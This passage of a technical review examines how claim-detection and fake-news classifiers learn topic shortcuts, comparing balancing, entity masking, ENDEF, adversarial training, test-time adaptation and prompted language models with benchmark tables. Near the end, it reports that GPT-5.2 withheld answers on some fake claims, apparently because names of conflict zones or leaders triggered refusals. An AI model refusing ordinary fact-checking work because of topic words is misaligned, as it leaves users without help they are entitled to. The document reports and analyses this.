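mDeBERTa was right for 99 per cent of Hindi texts but only 88 per cent of English ones. Hyben and colleagues attribute the differences between languages to how they express claims, but that does not easily explain this gap. The translated negatives are probably easier, since Nemotron-4 also did better on them without having been trained on MultiCW. But where only the negatives were translated, mDeBERTa gained a further five points and Nemotron-4 only two. This suggests that mDeBERTa learned to treat signs of translation, or of the LESA dataset, as evidence that a text is not check-worthy, though there are too few languages in each group to be sure.

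### TruthOverTricks

Balancing removes a link between topic and label. TruthOverTricks, the test that Wan and colleagues devised, does the opposite by making the link as strong as possible in training and then reversing it. They took up to 1,000 items from each of 16 datasets, with equal numbers of real and false items where possible. A topic classifier sorted the items into eight topics, which they combined into two groups:

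- Group A contains sports, entertainment, business and health.
- Group B contains lifestyle, science, politics and crime.

In the training data, all items from group A were real and all items from group B were false. In the test data, all items from group A were false and all items from group B were real. A detector that had learned only the topic would get every test item wrong, and one that guessed would get about half right. The control was again a random training sample of the same size.

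The test sets have only 11 to 77 items each, so the table pools all 639. The scores are the best of five runs.

| Detector | Random training sample (%) | Topic link reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 82 | 73 |
| BERT | 79 | 56 |
| CMTR | 82 | 52 |
| DisC | 85 | 56 |

In a test where topic predicted the label perfectly, DeBERTa performed best, while the other three detectors did little better than guessing. CMTR summarises a text before classifying it, and DisC is designed to separate causal features from spurious ones, but neither was more robust than plain BERT. Real corpora are usually less skewed than this test. The health items in the Twitter15 sample, for instance, include 51 false and 42 real. The test is closer to the case of a single event, such as Paul Walker's death, than to that of a broad topic.

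Wan and colleagues also propose a remedy, the Shortcut Mitigation Framework (SMF). A language model, Llama 3 8B, rewrites every text before the classifier trains on it or classifies it. The model paraphrases the text, summarises its facts or makes its tone emotionally neutral. Wan and colleagues tested SMF on shortcuts they had created by rewriting items with the language model. To create a tone shortcut, for example, they made real items formal and false items informal in the training data, then swapped the styles for the test.

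DeBERTa's accuracy averaged 80.2 per cent over the 16 datasets without an added shortcut. The table shows how far accuracy fell with one, and how much the best version of SMF recovered.

| Added shortcut | Without SMF (%) | With SMF (%) | Share of the loss recovered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word choice | 6.4 | 56.9 | 68 |
| Tone | 6.7 | 52.5 | 62 |
| Sentiment | 19.2 | 45.4 | 43 |
| Generic rewriting prompt | 11.2 | 36.2 | 36 |

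Wan and colleagues report relative improvements of up to 838 per cent, but these are large mainly because accuracy was close to zero beforehand. Even with SMF, DeBERTa was at best slightly better than guessing. Using the language model to imitate writers of a certain age or gender created hardly any shortcut, and SMF then lowered DeBERTa's score by about one to five points.

They did not test SMF on the topic shortcut. There is little reason to expect it to help, because a paraphrase or accurate summary of a claim about vaccines is still about vaccines.

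With their generic prompts, Wan and colleagues asked the language model to paraphrase some items, make others more convincing and expand others into news reports. They did not design these prompts to add a specific shortcut such as sentiment or word choice, but the detectors still learned which kind of rewriting went with which label. Similarly, if a developer fills a gap in a corpus by generating only the missing combination of topic and label, the classifier may learn to recognise the generator. Generating or rewriting texts for every combination in the same way would reduce that risk.

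### Topics that do not exist yet

Balancing can help somewhat with a new topic. The keyword rule rejects every post that does not mention the pandemic, including posts about next year's events. After balancing, the classifier classifies such posts by the content cue. If the cue works equally well for the new topic, accuracy is again 67 per cent.

Real content cues may not carry over to new topics so well. A classifier trained on balanced pandemic posts may have learned that case counts are verifiable without learning the same about vote counts. In *Event Detection from Social Media for Epidemic Prediction*, Parekh, Mac and colleagues (2024) trained models to find seven kinds of statement, such as reports of infection or death, in tweets about COVID-19. They drew similar numbers of tweets for each kind. The models also found such statements about monkeypox, Zika and dengue, scoring 10 points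 higher in F1 than models trained on a small amount of data about those diseases. But people describe all these diseases in similar words, and Parekh and colleagues had filtered out most tweets that expressed only feelings or opinions. The result is therefore only weak evidence about performance on elections or false positives on opinions.

Balancing the training data also leaves a new topic's base rate unknown. Suppose 10 per cent of posts about a new event are verifiable. The content cue appears in two thirds of those and one third of the rest, so a classifier trained on balanced labels would have a precision of 0.18. A developer could raise the threshold, but would need labelled posts about the event to know by how much. Two hundred such posts, the number that improved Abumansour and Zubiaga's detector on unfamiliar topics, would give a rough estimate.

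A text classifier trained to tell true statements from false ones can have almost nothing to learn from if the two sets are perfectly balanced. Wan and colleagues built two datasets from questions with known answers, such as when someone was last on the moon. They turned the correct answer into a true statement and a plausible wrong answer into a false one, so true and false statements covered the same kinds of subject in the same style. Their detectors did only slightly better than guessing.

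New events also bring back the correlation between topic and label. In the first days of a story, fact-checkers may have published only debunkings, so every labelled post about it is false. If a developer adds these posts to a balanced corpus, the event's name predicts the label, and no weighting can correct this until someone has labelled true posts about the same event.

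## Training methods that hide or discount topic words

Balancing the corpus requires posts with both labels on every topic, but many events have posts with only one label. Other methods leave the corpus as it is and change what the classifier can learn from it. Some hide the topic words, while others leave them visible but make them less useful during training.

### Masking names

Entity masking replaces the names of people, places and organisations with placeholders. A program called an entity tagger finds the names, so nobody has to label topics or events. The developer has to mask new posts the same way before classifying them.

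Murayama, Wakamiya and Aramaki (2021), in *Mitigation of Diachronic Bias in Fake News Detection Dataset*, tested whether masking could keep a classifier useful after events such as a change of president. They first measured which two-word phrases went with each label in four English datasets, using a variant of pointwise mutual information that gives common phrases more weight. Many of the phrases most closely linked to "fake" were names. In Constraint, a set of pandemic posts from 2020, 98 per cent of the occurrences of "donald trump" were in fake posts.

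They then trained BERT on five masked versions of each dataset. One fake post in Constraint claimed that 18 countries had asked India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, to lead a coronavirus task force. The table shows what each version does to "PM Modi" and how accurate the classifiers were. Accuracy on the same dataset is averaged over four tests, and accuracy on other datasets over 12. For the last column, they trained on fact-checked claims from 2012 to 2015 and tested on claims from 2016 to 2018.

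| Masking | "PM Modi" becomes | Same dataset (%) | Other datasets (%) | Later claims (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | PM Modi | 78.7 | 56.7 | 63.9 |
| Delete all names | PM | 76.8 | 60.6 | 65.9 |
| Replace names with their type | PM [person] | 77.4 | 59.1 | 63.9 |
| Replace people with their office or occupation | PM [Chief Minister of Gujarat] | 77.4 | 60.2 | 66.4 |
| The same, and delete other names | PM [Chief Minister of Gujarat] | 75.6 | 59.9 | 67.1 |
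| The same, and replace other names with their type | PM [Chief Minister of Gujarat] | 74.7 | 57.5 | 64.4 |

Masking lowered scores by one to four points on familiar data and raised them by up to four points on other datasets. Deleting the names worked about as well as replacing them with offices and occupations from Wikidata, a free database.

Individual results varied much more. A classifier trained on fact-checked claims correctly labelled 53 per cent of the pandemic posts without masking and 69 per cent when names were replaced with offices. On celebrity gossip, the same replacement lowered accuracy in all three tests, by one to seven percentage points. Some of this variation could be due to chance, because the gossip test set has only 100 articles and another test set has about 50.

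Masking can fail when the lookup returns an outdated office, as it did for Modi, who had been prime minister for six years by 2020. In a dataset about the 2016 US election, the second most common replacement was "Attorney General of Arkansas", presumably for Bill Clinton, who held that post in the 1970s. Even a correct office can become a shortcut. If most claims about Barack Obama in the training data are false, "President of the United States" will predict "false" just as his name did, and the classifier will apply that association to his successors.

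Masking also leaves related words in the text. "Coronavirus" stays in the Modi post because it is not the name of a person, place or organisation, so the keyword rule would still work in the invented corpus after ordinary entity masking. A developer could mask the name of the disease too, but other topic words would remain, as with word swaps.

Masking names loses the most information when the name is part of the claim. "Canberra is the capital of Australia" and "Sydney is the capital of Australia" both become "[place] is the capital of [place]", so no classifier could tell the true statement from the false one. This matters less for detecting verifiable claims, because the masked sentence is still recognisable as a factual assertion.

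### A separate branch for names

Zhu, Sheng and colleagues (2022), in *Generalizing to the Future*, let the classifier see the names but train a second model to account for their influence. Their motive was a collection of Chinese news posts from Weibo in which the link between names and labels changed sharply over time:

| Name | Items, 2010–17 | Fake | Items, 2018 | Fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
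| Donald Trump | 29 | 3% | 144 | 67% |
| Lionel Messi | 8 | 0% | 95 | 89% |
| Hong Kong | 212 | 73% | 59 | 27% |
| Beijing | 543 | 51% | 197 | 32% |

A classifier that learned to label every item about Trump as real would have been wrong about two thirds of those from 2018. However, the 3 per cent figure represents one fake item out of 29, so a model had few examples to learn that rule from. The reversal for Hong Kong is better evidence of the problem because it is based on far more training data.

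Their framework, ENDEF, has two branches. The main branch reads the whole text and gives it a score *r*ₚ, while the entity branch reads only the names and gives a score *r*ₑ. During training, the predicted probability that the item is fake is

*ŷ* = σ(α*r*ₚ + (1 − α)*r*ₑ)

where σ converts a score into a probability and α is 0.8. The training procedure minimises the error of *ŷ* plus 0.2 times the error that the entity branch makes by itself. When the classifier judges new items, the developer drops the entity branch and uses σ(*r*ₚ).

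Suppose the entity branch has learned to associate Trump with real items and gives an item about him a score of −3, while the main branch gives it 0, which favours neither label. The combined score is −0.6, a 35 per cent probability of "fake". If the item is real, the error is 0.35 instead of 0.5, so training pushes the main branch less strongly to rely on the name. If the item is fake, the error is 0.65, so the main branch learns more from this exception.

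ENDEF needs an entity tagger but no event labels, and it works with many kinds of classifier. Zhu and colleagues added it to five classifiers, trained them on older items and tested them on items from 2018. Macro-F1 rose by 1.1 to 2.6 points on Weibo and by 0.1 to 1.1 points on GossipCop, an English dataset with much longer articles. BERT, for example, went from 76.0 to 77.1 on Weibo. They cite an earlier experiment in which the performance of existing methods fell by about 10 per cent when they were tested on later news instead of a random split, so ENDEF probably recovers only a small part of the loss.

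The framework also randomly deletes or masks some words and names during training, but the published results do not separate the effect of this step from that of the second branch. The results also do not cover new items from the training period, so any loss of performance on familiar news is unknown.

ENDEF was also tested on ten months of data from a working Chinese detection system, with 30,977 real items and 774 fake ones. The absolute scores are confidential for business reasons. For the best classifier, which the system now uses, F1 on fake news rose by 2.4 per cent in relative terms, which would raise a score of 0.40 to about 0.41. Accuracy improved for four of the five classifiers and fell by 0.8 per cent for the other.

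The main branch still takes the names as input, and nothing prevents it from using them. The entity branch also receives only what the tagger finds, so it would miss "coronavirus" for the same reason masking does.

### Penalising a classifier that recognises the event

Adversarial training targets everything in a post that reveals the event, whether or not it is a name. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2018), in *EANN*, used it for posts with text and images:

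1. An encoder turns the post into a list of numbers.
2. A detector uses the numbers to predict whether the post is fake.
3. A second network, the event discriminator, uses the same numbers to predict which event the post is about.
4. Training adjusts the discriminator to name the event more accurately, but adjusts the encoder to help the detector and mislead the discriminator.

The encoder thus minimises *L*(detector) − λ*L*(discriminator), where each *L* is a network's error and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The method needs an event label for every training post but not for new posts. Wang and colleagues created the labels for their Weibo data by grouping similar posts.

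The test events did not appear in the training data. On a Twitter dataset in which one event accounted for more than 70 per cent of the tweets, the discriminator raised accuracy from 64.8 to 71.5 per cent. On Weibo, where no event was so dominant, it raised accuracy from 79.5 to 82.7 per cent. The gain was larger on Twitter, as one would expect if the discriminator reduced reliance on the dominant event. But the model used images as well as text, both with and without the discriminator, so the figures do not show how much of the gain came from ignoring topic words.

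The penalty can conflict with the task when topic and label are correlated. Suppose an encoder for the invented corpus recorded only whether each post contained a verifiable claim, and did so without error. The discriminator could predict "pandemic" for the verifiable posts and "other" for the rest. It would be right 80 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent if it always predicted "pandemic". Training would therefore penalise the encoder for recording the correct label.

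Weighting the posts by topic and label first would remove this conflict, because the label would then carry no information about the topic. Weighting cannot do this when all of an event's posts share a label, as with Paul Walker's death. In that case, the encoder cannot learn the label without also encoding some information about the event.

### The methods compared on new disasters

The most direct comparison of these methods comes from a related task, sorting disaster tweets by the kind of information they contain, such as reports of damage or missing people. In *Generalizing to Unseen Disaster Events*, Seeberger, Freisinger and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers for this task and tested them on later disasters. The table gives macro-F1 on three datasets.

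| Training method | HumAID | CrisisLex | TREC-IS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary BERT | 68.6 | 51.8 | 50.4 |
| Adversarial, as in EANN | 69.4 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| Masking event words | 69.1 | 54.4 | 52.7 |
| Combined method | 70.7 | 56.3 | 54.1 |

Masking is much simpler than adversarial training but beat it on two of the three datasets. The combined method randomly masks half of the event words, adds a branch for event words like the one in ENDEF, and uses a separate set of attention weights for each type of disaster. Removing the branch lowered F1 by 0.4 to 1.7 points.

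Training the branch first and the main classifier afterwards gave very low F1 scores, between 20 and 26. Seeberger and colleagues think the branch had learned useful signals along with the event's peculiarities, so the main classifier never learned those signals. The choice of event words can also hide useful signals. Seeberger and colleagues include numbers, such as casualty figures, because these are specific to one disaster. In a detector of verifiable claims, a number is often the best evidence that a post makes a claim, so hiding numbers would remove that evidence.

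The study also suggests that such methods may reduce performance on familiar events. When the team trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations, ordinary BERT's representations gave the best results on events from the training data, even though BERT did worse on new events.

### Training for the worst group

Worst-group optimisation replaces the usual training goal of a low average error. The developer sorts the posts into groups, such as every combination of topic and label, and minimises the error in whichever group currently has the highest:

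minimise over θ: max over *g* of *L*(θ, *g*)

where θ stands for the classifier's weights and *L*(θ, *g*) is its average error in group *g*. In the invented corpus, the keyword rule is always wrong for pandemic posts without a verifiable claim, so its accuracy in the worst group is zero. The content cue is right for two thirds of every group and therefore wins. As with balancing, the cost is lower accuracy on the original mix of posts.

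As with weighting, a large network can get around this goal by memorising the smallest groups. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that low training error on a small group does not guarantee good accuracy on new examples from it. Developers therefore combine the method with strong limits on the size of the network's weights and stop training early.

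Korakakis and colleagues compared worst-group optimisation with their own method, InterpoLL, which does not need group labels. InterpoLL first trains a small model and treats the examples that model gets wrong as exceptions to the shortcut. While training the main model, it blends the internal representation of each ordinary example with that of an exception that has the same label. The table gives accuracy for BERT on FEVER, where the task is to check claims against evidence, and on CivilComments, a set of online comments labelled for toxicity.

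| Test | Ordinary training (%) | Worst-group (%) | InterpoLL (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER, familiar data | 88.4 | 87.5 | 87.8 |
| FEVER, unfamiliar data | 55.9 | 64.1 | 68.7 |
| CivilComments, average | 85.2 | 82.1 | 84.7 |
| CivilComments, minority groups | 63.5 | 69.5 | 73.9 |

Worst-group optimisation raised scores on the hard cases by six to eight points but lowered overall scores by one to three, and InterpoLL did better on both measures. The shortcuts tested involve wording and mentions of social groups, so the gains may differ for news topics. Both methods also depend on training examples that run against the shortcut. The 80 Paul Walker posts contain none, and a future event belongs to no existing group. *AGRO* (2022), which trains a second model to find the groups where errors concentrate, reports limited improvement when the test data are very different from the training data.

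*Unseen Fake News Detection Through Casual Debiasing* (Gong, Sinnott and colleagues, 2025) estimates which training items are biased towards an event and reduces their weight, also without event labels. Its detector reads a post together with its replies and reposts, so it is of little use before people have reacted. The researchers trained it on general rumours in one language and tested it on COVID-19 rumours in another. It correctly classified 75.4 per cent of the Chinese items and 69.3 per cent of the English ones, while the best of eight older methods reached 63.1 and 62.1 per cent. About 63 per cent of the items in both test sets were fake, so the older methods were no more accurate than labelling every item fake.

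Those results are good, but the weighting could backfire on a skewed corpus. An item keeps its weight if the classifier scores its label as likely and its pattern of replies as normal. A classifier that has already learned a keyword rule scores the labels of exceptions as unlikely, so the weighting would discount the posts that worst-group optimisation emphasises. The developer must also guess in advance what share of the items is unbiased.

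### Leaving the topic out or putting it in

A developer can also avoid topic words by giving the classifier only features that should not depend on the topic. *A Topic-Agnostic Approach for Identifying Fake News Pages* (Castelo, Almeida and colleagues, 2019) used about 160 such features, including the frequency of each part of speech, readability scores, emotional vocabulary and the number of advertisements on the page. The paper compared this classifier with one that used about 800,000 features, most based on particular words and phrases.

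The smaller set did not reduce accuracy on familiar topics. On a collection of political pages, accuracy was 83 per cent with the smaller set and 76 per cent with the larger one. Training on celebrity gossip and testing on election news gave 70 per cent with the smaller set and 59 per cent with the larger. Training on election news and testing on celebrity gossip gave 63 and 59 per cent.

The labels for the political pages come from 137 websites, and the team sampled the same number of pages from each site every year. Layout and advertising can identify a website, so a classifier tested on a later year could still succeed by recognising the publisher. This is less of a problem for the test between gossip and elections, because the two kinds of news probably come from mostly different sites. Some of the features also depend on topic, such as the share of words about health, which would be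 high in almost any post about a pandemic. Most of the page features do not exist for tweets.

Faye and colleagues took the opposite approach and gave their propaganda detector the topic as an explicit input, along with the article's genre and 23 persuasion techniques such as exaggeration. Automatic classifiers supplied all these labels, which the detector combines with a numerical summary of the article's words. Faye and colleagues tested it on a random split and on three splits that changed the sources, their political leaning or their credibility.

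The scores do not support their conclusion that the extra inputs make the detector more robust. Without the extra inputs, the detector had an accuracy of 79.45 per cent and an F1 of 88.54 on two splits, and an accuracy of 20.54 per cent and an F1 of zero on the others, the same scores as a program that gives every article the same label. With the extra inputs, accuracy was between 69.9 and 79.5 per cent, never higher than a program would get by always answering "propaganda". All the articles also concern the war in Ukraine, so none of the splits tests the detector on a new subject.

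Seeberger and colleagues provide better evidence for using the topic. Their classifier receives the type of disaster and uses it to select attention weights. Replacing the type-specific weights with one shared set lowered F1 by 0.2 to 1.7 points. In that task, the type of disaster helps the classifier interpret a tweet. A topic label in the invented corpus would only repeat information already present in the pandemic's name, so the best classifier would still follow the keyword rule.

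### Adapting to a new topic without labels

All the methods so far finish training before the new topic appears. Test-time adaptation continues to adjust the classifier as unlabelled posts arrive. Lang and colleagues developed a version called RADAR for news videos, which uses the images, text and speech. For each new video, it works as follows:

1. Find similar videos among those that arrived recently, which are probably about the same event.
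2. Keep the ones that the classifier labels with confidence.
3. Move the new video's internal representation closer to theirs.
4. Combine the classifier's prediction for the new video with its predictions for the similar ones to create a provisional label.
5. Train briefly on that label, then give the final prediction.

RADAR needs neither true labels for the new videos nor access to the original training data. Lang and colleagues trained a classifier on each of three datasets and adapted it to the other two. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six combinations, first with videos in random order and then with them arriving roughly one event at a time. Tent is an older method that only makes the classifier more confident in its predictions.

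| Method | Random order (%) | Event by event (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 60.6 | 60.6 |
| Tent | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| RADAR | 65.8 | 64.1 |

When videos arrived event by event, Tent was hardly better than always choosing each dataset's more common label, which would be right 56 per cent of the time. Most events in these datasets have a dominant label. If a run of videos is mostly fake, a method that rewards confidence can push the classifier towards labelling every video fake. RADAR avoided this collapse but gained less than four points over no adaptation. Abumansour and Zubiaga's detector gained ten points in average precision from 200 labelled tweets on a new topic, although the tasks and measures differ too much for a close comparison.

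RADAR also assumes that confident predictions are usually correct. But a classifier with a topic shortcut can be confident and wrong. For example, the keyword rule confidently misclassifies a pandemic opinion that mentions a figure. RADAR would use such a wrong prediction as a reference for similar posts and train the classifier on its own mistake.

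## Language models and retrieved evidence as alternatives

All the remedies so far start from a labelled corpus. A developer can instead give a general language model the definition of a verifiable claim and ask whether a post fits it. The prompt can include a handful of labelled examples (few-shot) or none (zero-shot). Neither kind of prompt shows the model that 75 per cent of the pandemic posts in the invented corpus are verifiable, so the model cannot learn the keyword rule from that corpus.

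Topic can still influence the answer, because the text used to pretrain a language model contains associations of its own. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) planted links between family names and personal attributes in artificial training data. Models trained on that data made confident errors, and larger models were affected too. *BAIT* (2026) had six language models mark passages in news articles that could trigger a reader's biases. One sentence merely attributed a factual claim to a public health agency, and all six models marked it as a trigger for authority bias. Of the passages marked for that bias, 53 per cent came from articles in which annotators had found no such trigger. Claim detection is a different task, but a model could react similarly to "health agency" there.

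Few-shot examples can also introduce topical correlations. If the example of a claim is about vaccines and the example of an opinion is about football, the model may treat the subject as part of the definition of each category. Including both a claim and an opinion on each subject would avoid this. None of the tests described below measured this effect.

### Searching for evidence before deciding

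RAVE, the system by Li and Zubiaga, adds web search to the detection of verifiable claims:

1. A prompt extracts the people, organisations, places, events and central objects in a post.
2. The system searches Google for each of them and collects short snippets.
3. It scores each snippet as 0.6 × relevance + 0.4 × credibility. Relevance is the snippet's similarity to the post, and credibility depends on the type of website.
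4. GPT-4o receives the post with the three best snippets and their scores, and decides whether the post contains a verifiable claim.

Li and Zubiaga tested it on the pandemic tweets of CheckThat! 2022 and on sentences from political debates.

| Input to GPT-4o | Tweets: precision | Tweets: recall | Tweets: F1 | Debates: precision | Debates: recall | Debates: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.842 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.664 |
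| Text and random snippets | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.836 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.693 |
| Text and top search results | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.857 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.691 |
| RAVE | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.857 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.695 |

The benefit was small. On the 251 tweets, the figures imply that RAVE found six more claims than GPT-4o did from the text alone, but also made three more false positives. Ordinary search results gave the same F1. On the debates, random snippets produced nearly all of the improvement, so the quality of the evidence cannot have contributed much.

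GPT-4o's recall was about 30 points lower on debates than on pandemic tweets, although nobody had trained it on pandemic tweets for this task. Li and Zubiaga attribute the difference to how vague the debate sentences are. About 30 per cent of the verifiable ones name no entity, compared with 5 per cent of the verifiable tweets. This vagueness may also explain some of the misses that Hyben, Kula and colleagues saw on debates.

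Searching by entity could also bias the results towards famous subjects. An opinion about Pfizer will bring up plenty of pages from credible sites, while a factual claim that names nobody may bring up none. RAVE passes the relevance and credibility scores to GPT-4o as signs of verifiability, so these scores could cause it to mislabel both posts. The published errors don't settle whether this happens, because two posts about the pandemic were misclassified in opposite directions. RAVE wrongly accepted a campaign promise about mask mandates and missed a sarcastic tweet comparing the contents of the COVID-19 vaccine with KFC's secret recipe.

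### Correcting a model with labelled neighbours

Small language models are cheap to run but often misjudge check-worthiness. Amatya, V and Setty (2026), in *Calibrating Small Language Models for Claim Check-Worthiness Detection*, correct their scores with a set of labelled claims. For each new claim, the method finds the *k* most similar labelled claims and computes

θ = *ĉ* + (1/*k*) Σ (*Y*ⱼ − *ĉ*ⱼ)

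where *ĉ* is the model's score for the new claim, *ĉ*ⱼ is its score for neighbour *j*, and *Y*ⱼ is that neighbour's label, 1 for check-worthy and 0 otherwise. A corrected score above 0.5 means "check-worthy".

They tested the method on the 2016 US presidential debates, using 1,314 labelled statements from 2012, and on English data from CheckThat! 2024, using 2,406 labelled claims. The language models also received written criteria and six fixed examples. The table gives weighted F1 with ten neighbours.

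| Model | Debates, before | Debates, after | CheckThat!, before | CheckThat!, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 0.114 | 0.721 | 0.179 | 0.822 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.568 | 0.760 | 0.688 | 0.827 |
| Fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa | 0.789 | 0.820 | 0.754 | 0.837 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.843 | 0.846 | 0.835 | 0.863 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.832 | 0.858 | 0.855 | 0.899 |

Before the correction, the smallest model labelled everything check-worthy. Averaging the neighbours' labels without using the model gives about 0.70 on the debates and 0.81 on CheckThat!, so nearly all of the smallest model's final score comes from the labelled data rather than the model.

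That matters because the correction can bring a skewed corpus back in. Suppose a cautious model gives every verifiable claim in the invented corpus a score of 0.6 and every opinion 0.3, so that all its decisions are right. A developer then applies the correction:

- A pandemic opinion has ten pandemic posts as neighbours, eight of them claims. Their average label is 0.8 and their average score 0.54, so the correction adds 0.26. The opinion rises to 0.56 and becomes a false positive.
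- A claim about another subject has ten neighbours of which only one is a claim. Their average label is 0.1 and their average score 0.33, so the correction subtracts 0.23. The claim falls to 0.37 and becomes a false negative.

These are the same errors the keyword rule makes. They arise only if the neighbours share the post's topic but not its form. If the opinion's neighbours were all opinions, the correction would correctly lower its score to zero. Amatya and colleagues balanced the labels in their calibration sets overall, not within topics, and they give no results by topic. This problem might explain one of their examples, in which the correction, using three neighbours, lowered the score of a check-worthy statement about African-American communities in inner cities from 0.80 to 0.07.

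The uncorrected scores of the two large models are encouraging, since both models beat the fine-tuned classifier on both datasets. In earlier results, fine-tuned systems did better. According to *When Hate Meets Facts* (2026), they consistently beat prompted ones in the CheckThat! contests up to 2024, and the older language models that Hyben and colleagues tested on MultiCW also trailed fine-tuned ones. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 appear to be the newest models with published scores on check-worthiness, but their developers have since released stronger ones, so these scores are not an upper limit. On the related task of judging scientific claims against supplied evidence, *SciTrue* (2026) reports an F1 of 84.5 per cent for the more recent GPT-5.5, but that test does not compare topics either.

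### Prompted and fine-tuned models on three stories

In *Long Live Fine-Tuning*, Lee, Tian and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches topic by topic. The task was to classify 900 Reddit comments by whether the writer believed a piece of misinformation, corrected it or did neither. The comments concerned three claims, about who owns California's water, Donald Trump recommending bleach against COVID-19, and a deported man's supposed gang tattoos. Each claim had 100 comments of each kind, so topic could not predict the label.

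The language models received either generic labels, such as "spreads misinformation", or labels written for each story, such as "outrage" and "photoshop". The table gives macro-F1.

| Model | Labels in the prompt | Water | Bleach | Tattoos |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Generic | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Story-specific | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Generic | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.41 |
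| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Story-specific | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| RoBERTa | None (fine-tuned) | 0.69 | 0.62 | 0.56 |

Lee and colleagues emphasise that RoBERTa averaged 0.62 and the best language model 0.50, but the language model's score is for generic labels. With story-specific labels, Sonnet averaged 0.57. Its F1 on comments expressing belief rose from 0.17 to an average of 0.55, slightly above RoBERTa's 0.52. The team wrote these labels after reading the annotated comments, so the results may somewhat overstate the improvement.

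The low scores with generic labels may partly reflect the annotation. For the bleach story, the "belief" category included ridicule and political humour, and for the water story it included anger at billionaires. "No" could be a reasonable answer to whether such a comment "spreads misinformation". RoBERTa could learn these conventions because it trained on 240 comments about each story.

The comparison does not show which approach works better on a new topic, because RoBERTa had always seen the test topic in training. A learned cue such as anger at billionaires would not help it recognise belief in a vaccine rumour. Testing RoBERTa on a topic held out of its training data would be a fairer comparison with a language model that is given no examples.

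### Remembering how a story ended

When a language model is asked whether a claim is true, its answer may draw on training data that reports how the claim was later judged. In April 2020, Facebook treated the claim that COVID-19 was made in a laboratory as false and removed posts repeating it. In May 2021, it allowed them again. A later model's training data probably covers both decisions, but a fact-checker in 2020 could not have known about the second.

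In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) looked for this kind of memory in AVeriTeC, a dataset of real claims with verdicts and web evidence. They asked language models to judge 2,554 claims without evidence, first as written and then with the names masked. About two thirds of the claims were false. The control was GPT-2-XL, whose training text ends in 2017, before nearly all the claims were made.

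| Model | Accuracy, names visible (%) | True claims recognised, names visible (%) | True claims recognised, names masked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 71.0 | 42.1 | 13.1 |
| phi-4 | 71.7 | 27.7 | 3.9 |
| GPT-2-XL | 60.6 | 39.4 | 68.6 |

Qwen's accuracy fell by only three points, because it also rejected more of the false claims. A developer who looked only at accuracy would have missed the change.

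Lu and Setiawan attribute most of the loss to memory because GPT-2-XL's performance rose instead. This is a weak control because GPT-2-XL was less accurate than a program that always answers "false" and may not have understood what the masks removed. Masking also damaged some claims. The entity tagger labeled COVID-19 as a person, so a claim about Russia's vaccine became one about a place developing a vaccine to fight a person, which even a model without memory might well reject.

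They also point out that Qwen's confidence fell about three times as much on true claims as on false ones. But Qwen had called few false claims true before masking, so its confidence in them had less room to fall. Masking cut its "true" answers by 69 per cent among true claims and 59 per cent among false ones. Much of the change therefore looks like a general shift towards "false", with some loss of real knowledge. The names clearly affected the verdicts, and what the models remembered about them would not help with an event that happened after training.

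### Fictional names in recent news

In *LiveFact*, Xu, Jin and colleagues (2026) used more recent events and a less destructive change. They collected 737 news events from November 2025 and had a language model write 4,392 claims about them, about a third each real, fake and ambiguous. Researchers then checked the claims. The tested models receive a claim, a background note and dated evidence.

For the entity-shift test, the team replaced the names in all three with fictional ones, for example "Trump" with "Wannetta". The evidence still matches the claim, so the correct answer stays the same. They ran this test on three small open models, both as released and after fine-tuning on the benchmark's answers. The table shows accuracy for two of the models, with evidence published up to three days after the event.

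| Model | Real names (%) | Fictional names (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 77.0 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, trained on the answers | 99.9 | 84.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 48.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on the answers | 96.5 | 82.7 |

The models as released lost only two to six points of accuracy when the names in the claims were swapped, which suggests that their verdicts depended little on familiar names. The models trained on the answers lost about 14 or 15 points but still did far better than the released models. They had presumably memorised other words in the claims, so even a small loss under a name swap doesn't rule out memorisation. The paper also reports that the swap changed only 1.5 per cent of the released Qwen model's answers, but this figure must be wrong, because so few changes could not have lowered the model's accuracy by 5.6 points.

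Xu and colleagues did not run the swap on larger models, but they examined GPT-5.2's errors on 1,390 fake claims that the evidence contradicted. It called only 0.2 per cent of them real, but it called 10.6 per cent ambiguous and gave no answer for 6.0 per cent. They believe that words such as the names of conflict zones and political leaders triggered the refusals. If so, a safety filter can create its own keyword problem by making a system miss false claims about wars more often than false claims about sport. Xu and colleagues do not break the refusals down by topic, which would help test this.

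### Thin evidence on new events

Thibault and colleagues found that many claims are impossible to judge without a search. A veracity system therefore needs outside evidence, and it can legitimately use topic words to search for it, but how much it finds depends on the topic and the date. In *LiveFact*, the evidence available three days before an event was enough to judge only 694 of the 4,392 claims as real or fake, compared with 2,794 by the day of the event.

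Lu and Setiawan measured what later evidence adds. They gave Qwen3-14B up to five pieces of evidence for each of 2,513 AVeriTeC claims, either from any date or only from before the claim:

| Claims | Number | Earlier evidence only (%) | Evidence from any date (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With dated earlier evidence | 1,152 | 82.4 | 85.5 |
| Without dated earlier evidence | 1,361 | 74.6 | 83.5 |
| All | 2,513 | 78.2 | 84.4 |

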